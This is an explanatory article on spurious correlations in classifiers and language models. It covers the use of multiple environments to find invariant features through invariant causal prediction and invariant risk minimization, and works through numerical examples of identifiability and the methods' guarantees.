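# Identifying invariant latent factors from several environments, and removing spurious correlations in language models

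## Spurious correlations, environments and latent factors

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in a classifier's training data but breaks when the conditions behind the data change. A classifier that relies on such a feature, called a shortcut, becomes less accurate when the link breaks. One family of methods looks for shortcuts by comparing data from several environments. An environment is a condition under which data is collected, such as a country, a year or a website, and each has its own probability distribution. The methods keep what stays the same across environments and discard what varies. They come from causal inference, where the variables are usually named and measured. The problem is harder in language models, because features are encoded in long vectors and nobody knows in advance which combination of numbers represents which feature.

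*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates spurious correlations with the standard example of a hypothetical network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pastures and most of the camel pictures show deserts, so the network can score well by labelling every green landscape a cow and every beige one a camel. It then fails when shown a cow on a beach.

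That is a thought experiment, but something close to it happens with real photographs. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, put pictures of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. For an animal in a pasture the service gave the tag "cow" with 99% confidence. For one on a beach, its five most confident tags covered the water, the shore and the absence of people, and no animal. A few photographs prove little, so they also measured the effect with automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Their classifier learned from ten camera sites. On new pictures from those ten sites it got 19% wrong, and on pictures from nine other sites 41%. Cropping each picture to the animal brought the errors down to 8% and 20%. That is still more than a doubling, so the scenery around the animal cannot be the whole of it. (The pictures remain in use: *WildIng*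 (2026) tests on them too.)

In text, a single word can be a spurious feature, like the grass in the earlier example. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) fits a logistic regression on word counts to sentences from film reviews. The word "spielberg" got a large positive weight because many of Steven Spielberg's films have good reviews. "Seagal", the name of an actor in martial-arts films, got a more negative weight than "failure". Testing on other sentences from the same collection will not reveal the fault, since Spielberg's films do just as well there. It appears when he makes a bad film and the classifier labels criticism of it as positive.

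A correlation in the data does not prove that a model uses it. MNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs labelled as implication, contradiction or neither. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found in *UNMASK* that the odds of a contradiction in MNLI are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. They also found a much stronger pattern, with an odds ratio of about 10, that neither of the two models they tested relied on. However, *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that larger language models rely on accidental correlations between sentence structure and subject area.

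### Why more data does not help and a second environment can

Suppose a word carries no information, so that half the sentences containing it are positive and half negative. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, model a biased collector who, on meeting the word in a negative sentence, throws the sentence away with probability r and draws another. Of every 100 sentences with the word, the 50 positive ones survive, and so do 50(1 − r) of the negative ones. The share of positive sentences among the survivors is

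P(positive | word) = 50 / (50 + 50(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0.5, that is two thirds. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more sentences only reduces the random scatter around two thirds, which gives a more exact estimate of the wrong number. The wildlife camera results are consistent with this. When Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, a half and all of the cropped images from each site, accuracy at new sites was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%.

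Data in which the link has a different strength does help. In the cow example of Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass, and 90% in another's. Suppose for simplicity that camels stand on sand at the same rates and that the two animals are equally common. Then a picture with a green background shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second, while the animal's shape is an equally good guide in both. If we pool equal numbers of pictures from each country, the probability becomes 0.85, and green looks like any other useful feature. Shuffling data from different sources together, which is routine in machine learning, removes the information about how the link varies between them.

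Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) build a text version in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They first corrupt 20% of the labels in a set of book reviews, so even a perfect reading of the reviews can match only about 80% of the labels. They then insert one of two marker words into each review, one for each label. The marker matches the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and never in the test. In the pooled training data, the marker also matches about 80% of the labels.

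A second environment doesn't help if the spurious link is equally strong there. Pooling data from several environments isn't enough either, because the method has to take account of which environment each example came from. Beery and colleagues found that, with ordinary training, going from two camera sites to ten made little difference at new sites, though they expected the gap to narrow with many more than ten.

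Comparing environments also avoids the dispute over which correlations are spurious. Wang and Culotta leave the decision to human annotators and count "wonderful" as genuine evidence. Gardner and colleagues hold that in a proper test of language understanding no single word should predict the label, not even "amazing". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes "Titanic", which correlates with good reviews because of how people collect reviews of famous films, from "not", which does change what a sentence means. With several environments, one can measure whether a correlation changes between them. This is a narrower question, and the answer applies only to the environments compared. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes the correlations that stay stable as "more likely" to be the true ones.

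### Causes, effects and interventions

Why should some links survive a change of environment when others do not? The usual answer starts from a structural causal model, which Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, describe as a set of assignments, one per variable. Each assignment computes a variable from its direct causes and a noise term of its own, and the noise terms are independent of one another. Arrows run from causes to effects. A small case has three variables:

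```
X1  ------>  Y  ------>  X2
cause        label       effect of the label
```

In the book reviews, X1 is what the review says, Y is whether readers found it helpful, and X2 is the marker word, which depends on Y alone. Arjovsky and colleagues put numbers on the diagram:

- X1 := Gaussian noise with variance σ²
- Y := X1 + Gaussian noise with variance σ²
- X2 := Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1

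One environment has σ² = 10 and the other σ² = 20. The best linear predictions of Y and their average squared errors are as follows.

| Prediction from | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 1.00 X1 (error 10) | 1.00 X1 (error 20) |
| X2 alone | 0.95 X2 (error 0.95) | 0.98 X2 (error 0.98) |
| Both | 0.09 X1 + 0.91 X2 (error 0.91) | 0.05 X1 + 0.95 X2 (error 0.95) |

Only the rule that uses the cause alone has the same coefficient in both environments, but it is by far the worst predictor on the training data. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average error on the pooled data, so it puts nearly all the weight on X2.

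An intervention changes the assignment for one variable and leaves the other assignments as they were. It can be drastic, like setting X2 to a million regardless of Y, or mild, like changing the variance of a noise term. After the drastic intervention, predictions from the best two-variable rule for σ² = 10 are off by about 900,000. The rule that uses only X1 is exactly as accurate as before, because X2 does not occur in the assignment for Y. An intervention on X1 changes Y, but Y still depends on X1 in the same way.

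Real mechanisms can often change separately in this way. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature at weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, but the physics that makes high places cold is the same in both. The distribution of temperature given altitude therefore carries over from one country to the other, unlike that of altitude given temperature. They generalize this into a principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which changing one mechanism doesn't change the others. This is an assumption about the world, and it implies only that the link from X1 to Y stays the same when other mechanisms change. If readers changed their minds about what makes a review helpful, that would be an intervention on Y itself, and the old rule for predicting Y from X1 would fail.

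Even in the toy model, less is invariant than it seems. The noise in Y depends on σ², so the mean of Y given X1 stays the same while the variance of Y given X1 doubles. A method that requires the whole error distribution to match, such as Peters and colleagues' test for finding causes among measured variables, would reject the right answer here.

A feature can be a stable predictor of a label without being its cause. For example, a film's genre shapes the wording of its plot summary, not the reverse. Grunenwald and colleagues argue that the wording can still be a stable guide to genre, provided the proportions of the genres stay the same across environments. Shortcuts, similarly, need not be effects of the label. They can also come from a hidden common cause of the feature and the label, or from selective data collection, as in the example of cows on grass.

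### Latent factors and identifiability

All of this assumes that X1 and X2 have been measured. In a photograph, the measurements are pixels, and it would make little sense to draw a causal arrow from one pixel to "cow". The variables that matter are latent factors, such as the animal, the ground and the light, which shape the data but are not measured directly. Schölkopf and colleagues write the observed data as X = G(S1, …, Sn), where the S's are the factors and G is an unknown mixing function. Changing one factor, such as the camera's position, may change every pixel. The factors need not be statistically independent. Forks and knives often appear together, for example, but one would still want a separate variable for each. Causal representation learning, the programme their paper sets out, aims to recover such factors from raw data, together with their causal relations where possible.

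For each token (a word or piece of a word), each layer of a language model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation. To find out whether activations contain information about a property, researchers train a probe on them, which is a small classifier, usually linear. Grunenwald and colleagues use a classifier that is close to a probe. They leave a small language model unchanged, average its output vectors over a text into one vector of 768 numbers, and train only a linear layer on top.

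Those 768 numbers don't necessarily correspond to 768 variables. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that one can apply any invertible map to a representation and undo it in the classifier without changing the predictions. For example, rotating every activation by 45 degrees and rotating the probe's weights to match leaves every output the same. Some coordinate may happen to track sentiment, but a probe's accuracy is no evidence that any single coordinate does.

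Behind this lies the question of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine it uniquely, up to a stated ambiguity such as the order and scale of the factors. Latent factors often fail the test. Take two independent Gaussian factors with variance 1, say sentiment S1 and formality S2, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

T1 = (S1 − S2)/√2,  T2 = (S1 + S2)/√2.

T1 and T2 are again independent Gaussians with variance 1. If a mixing function first rotates them back and then applies G, the resulting data has exactly the same distribution as before. Even with unlimited data, one cannot tell from the data alone whether it arose from sentiment and formality or from two blends of them. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022) uses the Gaussian case to make this point. The rotation needs equal variances, but one can always rescale the factors first and have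 the mixing function undo the rescaling.

Other distributions have the same problem. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves that recovering independent factors from unlabelled data is impossible in general without assumptions about both the method and the data. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that the result also covers uniform factors, for which a nonlinear map must replace the rotation.

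A second environment can distinguish the original factors from their rotations. Suppose the mixing function is the same there and sentiment varies as before, but formality now has variance 4. S1 still has variance 1, while T1 and T2 both have variance 2.5 and are now correlated. Among all the rotations, only the original axes (up to sign and order) give one factor whose variance stays the same and another whose variance changes.

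### Three things that may stay the same

The word "invariant" covers three claims in this literature, and they are easy to confuse.

1. The label given the features: for given values of the features, the probability of the label, or at least its average, is the same in every environment. Checking this takes labelled data from each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues build a training objective around it.
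2. The distribution of a factor: the factor takes its values with the same frequencies in every environment, or at least with the same variance. Checking this takes no labels.
3. The representation when only the wording changes: two texts that mean the same thing get the same activation, or nearly. Checking this takes pairs of texts, such as a sentence and its paraphrase. The difference in wording is nuisance variation, meaning variation that should not affect the answer.

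A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the toy model, the distribution of X1 changes between environments, with variance 10 in one and 20 in the other, but the average of Y given X1 stays the same. A method that requires features to have matching distributions would discard X1, even though it is the cause of Y. Arjovsky and colleagues describe this as enforcing the wrong type of invariance. Beery and colleagues tried a similar method on the wildlife pictures, training the features so that the site of a picture could not be predicted from them, and saw no improvement.

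The marker words in the book reviews fail in the opposite way, because each marker's distribution is stable even though the marker is the shortcut. Half the reviews are helpful and half are not, so each marker appears in half of them, whether it matches the label 70% or 90% of the time.

Stability under rewording doesn't guarantee either of the other two. A paraphrased review of a Spielberg film will probably still contain the director's name, so a representation can ignore wording and still carry the shortcut. Conversely, a paraphrase may shift an activation in a direction that the probe ignores, which doesn't affect the prediction. The pairs are also imperfect. Ravuru and Srivastava had one language model edit sentences to remove a suspect pattern while keeping the meaning, and had another model check the edits. In an audit of 100 edits that passed the check, 94 kept the correct label.

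A representation that is identical for every text also passes all three tests. It has the same distribution in every environment, it doesn't change with wording, and the probability of the label given the representation is constant as long as the share of each label stays fixed. But it is useless because it carries no information about the text, so a method that requires invariance needs a second requirement, such as accuracy on the label or enough information to reconstruct the data.

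## Invariant causal prediction with measured variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced invariant causal prediction (ICP), a statistical procedure for comparing environments, in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. ICP takes a table with a target variable Y, candidate predictors X1 to Xp, and a column giving each row's environment. It returns a set of predictors, with a bound on the chance that the set contains anything other than direct causes of Y. The user doesn't need to know how the environments differ or which variables an intervention changed.

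If no environment intervenes on Y itself, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes is the same everywhere. This usually stops being true if one leaves out a cause or adds an effect of Y. The procedure has three steps:

1. For every subset of the predictors, including the empty one, test the hypothesis that Y given that subset has the same distribution in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets for which the test does not reject the hypothesis at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
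3. Output the variables that all the kept subsets share. If there are no kept subsets, output nothing.

Peters and colleagues mostly work with linear models and give two ways to test whether one regression fits every environment, with the same coefficients and error distribution. The first fits the regression on all environments but one and checks its predictions on the environment left out. The second, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its errors across environments.

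### The guarantee

Let S* be the set of direct causes. The guarantee is

P(output ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof is short. S* is one of the subsets in step 1, and the hypothesis is true for it, so a valid test rejects S* with probability at most α. If S* is not rejected, it is one of the sets in the intersection, so the intersection is a subset of S*.

ICP runs 2^p tests without the correction for their number that would normally be needed, because its output stays inside S* as long as it correctly keeps S*. Wrongly keeping another subset can only shrink the output, and wrongly rejecting one may enlarge it, but only within S*.

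The bound covers false inclusions but not omissions, so a procedure that never selected any variables would also satisfy it. Peters and colleagues simulated 100 kinds of random linear model, with 1,000 datasets for each. ICP kept the rate of false inclusions at or below the intended 5%, while every other method's rate reached 40% or more. But ICP was best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 kinds of model, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which exploits non-Gaussian noise.

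### A worked example

Take a chain in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2:

- Y = X1 + Gaussian noise with variance 1
- X2 = Y + Gaussian noise with variance s²

In environment A, X1 has variance 1 and s² = 1. In environment B, X1 has variance 4 and s² = 4. All means are zero, so the regression coefficients and the error variance determine the distribution of Y given each subset.

| Subset | Environment A | Environment B | Same? |
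|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (error variance 2) | 0 (error variance 5) | no |
| X1 | 1.00 X1 (1) | 1.00 X1 (1) | yes |
| X2 | 0.67 X2 (0.67) | 0.56 X2 (2.22) | no |
| X1 and X2 | 0.50 X1 + 0.50 X2 (0.50) | 0.80 X1 + 0.20 X2 (0.80) | no |

With enough data, the test rejects every set except {X1}, so the output is correct. We can now keep A the same and make B differ from it in other ways.

| What changes in B | Surviving subsets | Output |
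|---|---|---|
| variance of X1 and s², both to 4 | {X1} | X1 |
| only the variance of X1, to 4 | {X1}, {X1, X2} | X1 |
| only s², to 4 | none-set, {X1} | nothing |
| only the noise variance of Y, to 4 | no subset | nothing |

"None-set" is the empty subset. When only X1 changes, the pair {X1, X2} passes the invariance test even though X2 is an effect of Y, because the link from Y to X2 is as strong in B as in A. Intersecting the accepted subsets then removes X2. When only s² changes, Y has variance 2 in both environments, so the data are compatible with Y having no causes among the predictors. X1 is still a cause of Y, but this can't be proved from the comparison, so ICP leaves X1 out.

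The last row breaks the central assumption that no environment changes how Y arises from its causes. A user can tell this case from the one above it because no subset passes. With other variances, a wrong subset can pass. If X1 has variance 0.5 in B and the noise of Y has variance 1.5, then Y again has variance 2, and {X2} passes while {X1} fails. ICP still outputs no variables, because the empty subset also passes. In this model, given unlimited data, no change to the three variances can make ICP output X2, because the empty subset passes whenever {X2} does, and {X1} passes whenever {X1, X2} does.

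Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, gives the general conditions. The environments must differ enough that every subset containing a direct or indirect effect of Y fails the invariance test, and so does every subset missing a direct cause. Changing only X1 violates the first condition, and changing only s² violates the second. If both hold, the subsets that pass are exactly those that contain all the direct causes and no effects. There are usually several, because adding an irrelevant variable does not break invariance, and their intersection is S*.

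For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues prove that one suitable intervention on each variable other than Y is enough to identify all the causes of Y. A single intervention can also be enough if it acts on a cause of Y that all the other causes affect directly. With unlimited data, adding environments never shrinks the set of variables the method returns, which is empty when there is only one environment.

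ICP's output may not be a good set to predict from. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example in which X1 and X3 cause Y, X2 causes X3, and the environments change only X1 and X2. X2 can then replace X3, so {X1, X2} and {X1, X3} both pass the invariance test. ICP outputs X1, but a regression on X1 alone is not invariant. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) proposes taking the union of the smallest sets that pass instead. In this example the union is X1, X2 and X3, which all cause Y, though X2 does so indirectly.

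### Yeast genes and college degrees

Real data with known causes are rare. Peters and colleagues used a yeast experiment in which biologists had measured the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The ordinary samples formed one environment and the deletion strains the other. The strain without gene k can be used to check whether k affects another gene, so they kept it out of the data given to ICP. They did this by splitting the deletion strains into three groups and using the two that did not include that strain. They also dropped any strain that lacked the target gene, since deleting the target is an intervention on Y.

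Testing every subset of 6,170 genes is impossible, so for each target they picked ten candidates with a standard prediction method, then tested subsets of at most three. They set α at 1%, corrected for the number of deleted genes, and discarded any target that no subset fitted well. A predicted effect counted as correct if deleting the cause pushed the target's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its ordinary range. About 9.2% of random pairs meet this criterion.

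Eight of ICP's predictions could be checked against the deletion strains, and six were correct. Four other methods, two of them based on plain correlation, each got at most two of their eight highest-ranked pairs right. Random guessing gets four or fewer right 99.9% of the time, so ICP's result is very unlikely to be luck. But the result is sensitive to the settings. With a looser requirement on how well the model must fit, 9 of ICP's 21 predictions were correct. The check also counts indirect effects as correct, so it doesn't confirm that the causes are direct.

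Later work on the same experiment supports this. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) reports that ICP's first five predictions were all true, as were seven of its first nine. It's harder to say how many causes ICP misses. According to *Sample Selection Bias in Evaluation of Prediction Performance of Causal Models* (2021), the deletions show whether there is an effect for only about a quarter of all gene pairs, and about 6% of those pairs have a real effect under the paper's definition. That is still hundreds of thousands of effects, while ICP makes only a handful of predictions.

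In their second application, Peters and colleagues used observational records of 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 American high schools to study what causes a pupil to obtain a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils into two environments by whether they lived more or less than 10 miles from a four-year college. Such a split is legitimate if the splitting variable is not an effect of Y, and where pupils live comes before their degree. Peters and colleagues also assumed that distance has no direct influence on getting a degree. If this assumption is wrong, ICP will usually find fewer causes rather than false ones.

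The 13 attributes gave 8,192 subsets, of which 1,565 survived. For each attribute, Peters and colleagues combined the confidence intervals from all the surviving regressions into one interval. Only two of these 90% intervals excluded zero: a higher test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it. An attribute missing from a regression has coefficient zero there, so these two must appear in every surviving subset. Both findings are plausible, but Peters and colleagues note that the truth is difficult to verify. For example, ambition, which does not seem to be among the attributes, could raise both test scores and the chance of a degree.

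### Hidden variables and instruments

An unmeasured cause of Y is harmless if it is unrelated to the measured causes and the environments don't change it. It then acts as part of the noise. Trouble starts when it also affects a predictor. Suppose a hidden variable H has variance 1, and

- X = H + Z, where Z has variance 1 in environment A and 3 in B
- Y = X + H

The true effect of X on Y is 1, but regressing Y on X gives 1.5 in A and 1.25 in B, because X also carries information about H. The variance of Y is 5 in A and 7 in B, so the empty subset fails too, and ICP outputs nothing.

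In other cases the method outputs an indirect cause of Y instead of a direct one. Suppose X1 causes X2, X2 causes Y, a hidden variable affects both X2 and Y, and the environments change only X1. Then {X1} and {X1, X2} pass the invariance test, but {X2}, the only measured direct cause, fails, so the method outputs X1. Peters and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a standard assumption that rules out exact cancellations, the output may contain indirect causes of Y but none of its effects.

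They also propose a weaker hypothesis for such cases, which connects ICP to instrumental variables. An instrument is a variable that influences X, is unrelated to the hidden causes, and affects Y only through X. Economists use instruments to estimate effects when hidden variables would otherwise distort the estimates. The classical method is to predict X from the instrument and then regress Y on the prediction. This works only if the instrument shifts the average of X, and a single two-valued instrument is enough for only one predictor.

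One can instead treat the two values of the instrument as two environments, and look for a coefficient γ for which Y − γX has the same distribution in both. In the example, Y − γX has variance (2 − γ)² + (1 − γ)² Var(Z), which is the same in A and B only if γ = 1, the true effect. The classical method could not have estimated this effect, because the average of X is zero in both environments. Peters and colleagues prove that the idea also works with several predictors, if the variance of X shifts in a rich enough way.

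Ordinary regression no longer finds γ, however, and searching a grid of values takes time exponential in the number of predictors. *Causal Dantzig* (2017) avoids the search by assuming that interventions only add something to the predictors, as a larger Z does here. The average of X(Y − γX) is then the same in every environment at the true γ. In the example, the average of XY rises from 3 to 5 and that of X² from 2 to 4, so γ = (5 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1. On the yeast data, this method ranked the gene pairs differently from ICP, so the assumptions about hidden variables affect the results in practice.

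### The number of subsets

Thirteen predictors have 8,192 subsets to test, and thirty have more than a billion. Some shortcuts need no extra assumptions and leave the guarantee intact. For instance, if the empty subset passes the test, the output must be empty, so the search can stop. Other shortcuts assume that Y has at most a few causes, or first select promising predictors, as in the yeast study. If that selection misses a true cause with probability up to α, the guarantee weakens from 1 − α to 1 − 2α.

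A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that in linear models with two environments, it is NP-hard even to decide whether some non-empty subset of variables has the same, non-zero regression coefficients in both. An algorithm that solved every case quickly could therefore be used to solve a large class of other problems that have no known fast algorithm. The result holds even when the correlations are known exactly, so more data doesn't help.

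Typical cases may be easier than the worst case, however. Zhang and colleagues restate the search as an optimization problem with a yes-or-no variable for each predictor. A solver can then discard groups of subsets once a bound shows that none of them can beat the best one found so far. To test a predictor, they look for the most invariant subset that excludes it. If even that subset varies too much between environments, the predictor must belong to every invariant subset, and hence to S*. In simulations with ten predictors, their tests found more true causes than ICP and kept false inclusions below 5%. They also did better than ICP on measurements from a laboratory light tunnel, where the five true causes of a sensor reading are known.

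### Nonlinear models and unreliable tests

The guarantee holds without linearity, as long as there is a valid test of whether Y depends on the environment once the predictors in the subset are known. Such tests are hard to build for general relationships. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) compares several and finds that a simple approach is fairly robust. This approach fits one flexible model to the pooled data, then tests whether the model's errors have the same distribution in each environment. Even so, finding the causes becomes difficult when Y has more than two causes.

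Zhang and colleagues show that the fast test on pooled errors can miss a real change, which reduces power but leaves the guarantee intact. In their example, X1 causes Y, and X2 is a noisy copy of X1. The best coefficient on X2 is 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. A pooled regression gives 0.5, and its errors happen to have the same distribution in both environments, so the test accepts {X2} as well as {X1}. The two sets share no variable, so the output is empty.

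Rejecting too often is worse, because the procedure may then reject S* itself. Patel measured how often kernel-based tests, which assume no particular form for the relationship, reject subsets that are in fact invariant. At a nominal rate of 5%, two natural designs did so 49.3% and 100% of the time. The design Patel chose did better but still exceeded 5%. So the 95% guarantee of a nonlinear version of ICP depends on the validity of its test, which is hard to verify.

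### Why the candidates must already be variables

All of these methods choose among measured variables, so they can work with a language model if someone supplies the variables. *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations* (2026) uses medical variables named in advance. It estimates from a language model's answers how the variables correlate in different patient populations, treats the populations as environments, and applies ICP's test to the estimated correlations.

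Activations have no such columns. The 768 numbers per text in Grunenwald and colleagues' experiment would already mean about 10^231 subsets, and even a faster search would not be enough. Take the worked example again, with the original environments A and B, and suppose that we observe X1 and X2 only after a rotation by 45 degrees:

T1 = (X1 + X2)/√2,  T2 = (X2 − X1)/√2.

Regressing Y on T1 alone gives a coefficient of 0.71 in A and 0.61 in B, and regressing Y on T2 alone gives 0.71 in A and 0.28 in B. T1 and T2 together contain the same information as X1 and X2 together, so the pair fails as before, and the empty subset fails too. ICP therefore rejects every subset and outputs nothing. The cause can still be computed from the data as X1 = (T1 − T2)/√2, but finding it requires searching over combinations of the coordinates, not just subsets of them.

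## Learning invariant features with invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) does not need named variables. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a function Φ of the raw data, such as a weighted sum of coordinates or a neural network, such that the same classifier on top of Φ is optimal in every training environment. The 45-degree rotation that made ICP fail is not a problem for IRM, because IRM searches over combinations of coordinates as well as subsets.

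Let R_e be the average error in environment e, and w the classifier that turns features into a prediction. The objective is:

- minimize the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over the training environments,
- subject to the condition that, in each environment, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w.

For squared error and the usual classification loss, the best classifier computes the average of Y given the features. The condition therefore requires this average to be the same in every environment for feature values that occur in all of them. Minimizing the sum of errors rules out useless solutions such as a constant Φ.

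The goal is low error in the worst of many environments, including unseen ones. Minimizing the worst error among the training environments doesn't achieve this. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that doing so is equivalent to ordinary training with different weights on the environments, so the model still learns shortcuts.

### From the objective to IRMv1

The condition makes the problem hard, since checking a single Φ already requires a separate optimization in each environment. A penalty on the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment could replace the condition, but this penalty can grow as Φ approaches the right answer. Take the chain from the previous section, where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, and the variance of X1 and the noise variance s² of X2 are both 1 in environment A and both 4 in B. Let the features be X1 and cX2, and let w use only the first. As c shrinks,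 the best classifier's weight on the second feature grows, since it is 0.5/c in A and 0.2/c in B. The distance therefore grows without limit as c approaches zero and drops to zero only at c = 0, so gradient descent will not find c = 0, which is the right answer.

Arjovsky and colleagues instead penalize the slope, which is how fast the error in an environment changes as w varies. For a linear w and squared error, the slope is zero exactly when w is the best classifier for that environment. In the example, the squared slope is 4c² in both environments, which falls smoothly to zero as c does.

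That leaves a loophole. Multiplying Φ by a tiny number and dividing w by the same number keeps every prediction the same but makes the slope as small as one likes. They close it by fixing w. This loses nothing, because Φ can absorb any invertible change to the classifier, and for linear predictors they prove that w can simply be the number 1. Φ then outputs the prediction itself, and the practical version, IRMv1, is

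minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ].

The slope shows whether multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in environment e. For squared error, the slope is 2(E[f²] − E[fY]), where f is the prediction and E is the average within that environment. The penalty has weight λ, and setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

### The penalty on the worked example

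Let the predictor be aX1 + bX2. Least squares on equal amounts of data from A and B gives a = 5/7 and b = 2/7. This predictor has an error of 0.59 in A and 0.84 in B, while X1 alone has an error of 1 in both. In a new environment with s² = 25, the predictor's error is 2.55, while X1 alone still has an error of 1. Minimizing the larger of the two training errors gives 0.8X1 + 0.2X2, which has an error of 1.64 in the new environment.

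The pooled rule is the best compromise between A and B, but multiplying its predictions by 1.11 would reduce its error in A, and multiplying them by 0.97 would reduce its error in B. At a multiplier of 1, the slope of the error with respect to the multiplier is −0.24 in A and +0.24 in B. These slopes cancel in the pooled data, so ordinary training stops at this rule. IRMv1 squares the slopes before adding them, so they don't cancel.

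For the penalty to be zero, both slopes must be zero:

- A: a² + 2ab + 3b² − a − 2b = 0
- B: 4a² + 8ab + 9b² − 4a − 5b = 0

Subtracting the second equation from four times the first gives 3b² − 3b = 0, so b is 0 or 1. With b = 1, the first equation becomes a² + a + 1 = 0, which has no real solution. With b = 0, a is 0 or 1. The only solutions are therefore (0, 0), which always predicts zero, and (1, 0), which uses only the cause. The errors of (0, 0) are 2 and 5, so IRM selects (1, 0).

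Each equation describes an ellipse. With environment A alone, every point on the first ellipse would have zero penalty, including A's least-squares rule (½, ½), which has the lowest error. The second ellipse meets the first at only two points.

The location of the minimum depends on λ. With λ = 1, the pooled rule has an error of 1.43 and a penalty of 0.12, for a total of 1.55, which is still lower than the total of 2 for X1 alone. With λ = 100, the minimum is at about (0.99, 0.01). However, a large λ also creates a local minimum near (0, 0), where training can get stuck. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the problem is non-convex and that the result depends on the starting point.

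### Where IRM and ICP disagree

IRM requires only that the best prediction stay the same, while ICP also requires the errors to have the same distribution. In Arjovsky and colleagues' own example, where the variance σ² of both X1 and the noise of Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, the zero-penalty equation is

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

It can hold for two values of σ² only if b = 0, and then a is 0 or 1. So IRM accepts X1, which ICP rejects because the error variance changes.

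The four ways of changing environment B from the previous section show the difference more fully.

| What changes in B | ICP's output | IRM's choice |
|---|---|---|
| variance of X1 and s², both to 4 | X1 | X1 |
| only the variance of X1, to 4 | X1 | ½X1 + ½X2 |
| only s², to 4 | nothing | X1 |
| only the noise variance of Y, to 4 | nothing | X1 |

IRM finds the right rule in two cases where ICP finds nothing, but it fails in the second row. There, s² is the same across the environments, so ½X1 + ½X2 has zero penalty, and IRM selects it because its error is 0.5, compared with 1 for the right rule. At s² = 25, the selected predictor's error is 6.5. ICP's intersection step avoids this mistake, whereas IRM always returns a predictor and doesn't indicate that the environments were too alike.

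For linear models with d inputs and a representation of rank r (the number of independent combinations it keeps), Arjovsky and colleagues prove that slightly more than d − r + d/r suitably varied environments are enough for IRM. They call this estimate pessimistic because two environments were often enough in practice. They ran simulations with ten causes, ten effects and three environments, in some cases randomly rotating the variables before giving them to the learning methods. IRM estimated the coefficients more accurately than ordinary training and ICP in every setting.

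### Coloured digits

The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, in which a model must tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from a standard set of digit images. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that recognised every digit would score 75%. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

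Ordinary training scored 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test. IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%, and its test score was not far below the 73.0% of a network that saw only grey images. This shows that the penalty can work with a neural network. But the test favours IRM, because the two training environments differ in exactly the feature that later reverses. The result was also hard to reproduce reliably. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) got an average of 62.8% for IRM over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points.

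### A game between classifiers

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues replace the penalty with a game. Each environment has its own classifier, and the prediction is the average of their outputs. Training adjusts the classifiers in turn, each to reduce the average's error in its own environment. The game is in equilibrium when no change to a single classifier would reduce the average's error in that classifier's environment.

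"Invariant Risk Minimization Games" proves that the equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. Suppose some classifier w′ does better in environment e than the average of the environments' classifiers. With n environments, the classifier for e can change to n·w′ minus the sum of the others, which makes the average equal to w′, so the game was not in equilibrium. Unlike the derivation of IRMv1, this argument doesn't need linear classifiers.

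In the worked example, Φ determines whether the classifiers settle. If Φ passes on both X1 and X2, A's turn moves the average to (0.5, 0.5) and B's turn moves it to (0.8, 0.2). Each round lowers the weight on X1 by 0.6 in A's classifier and raises it by 0.6 in B's, so the classifiers never settle. If Φ passes on only X1, the best weight is 1 in both environments, and the game ends immediately.

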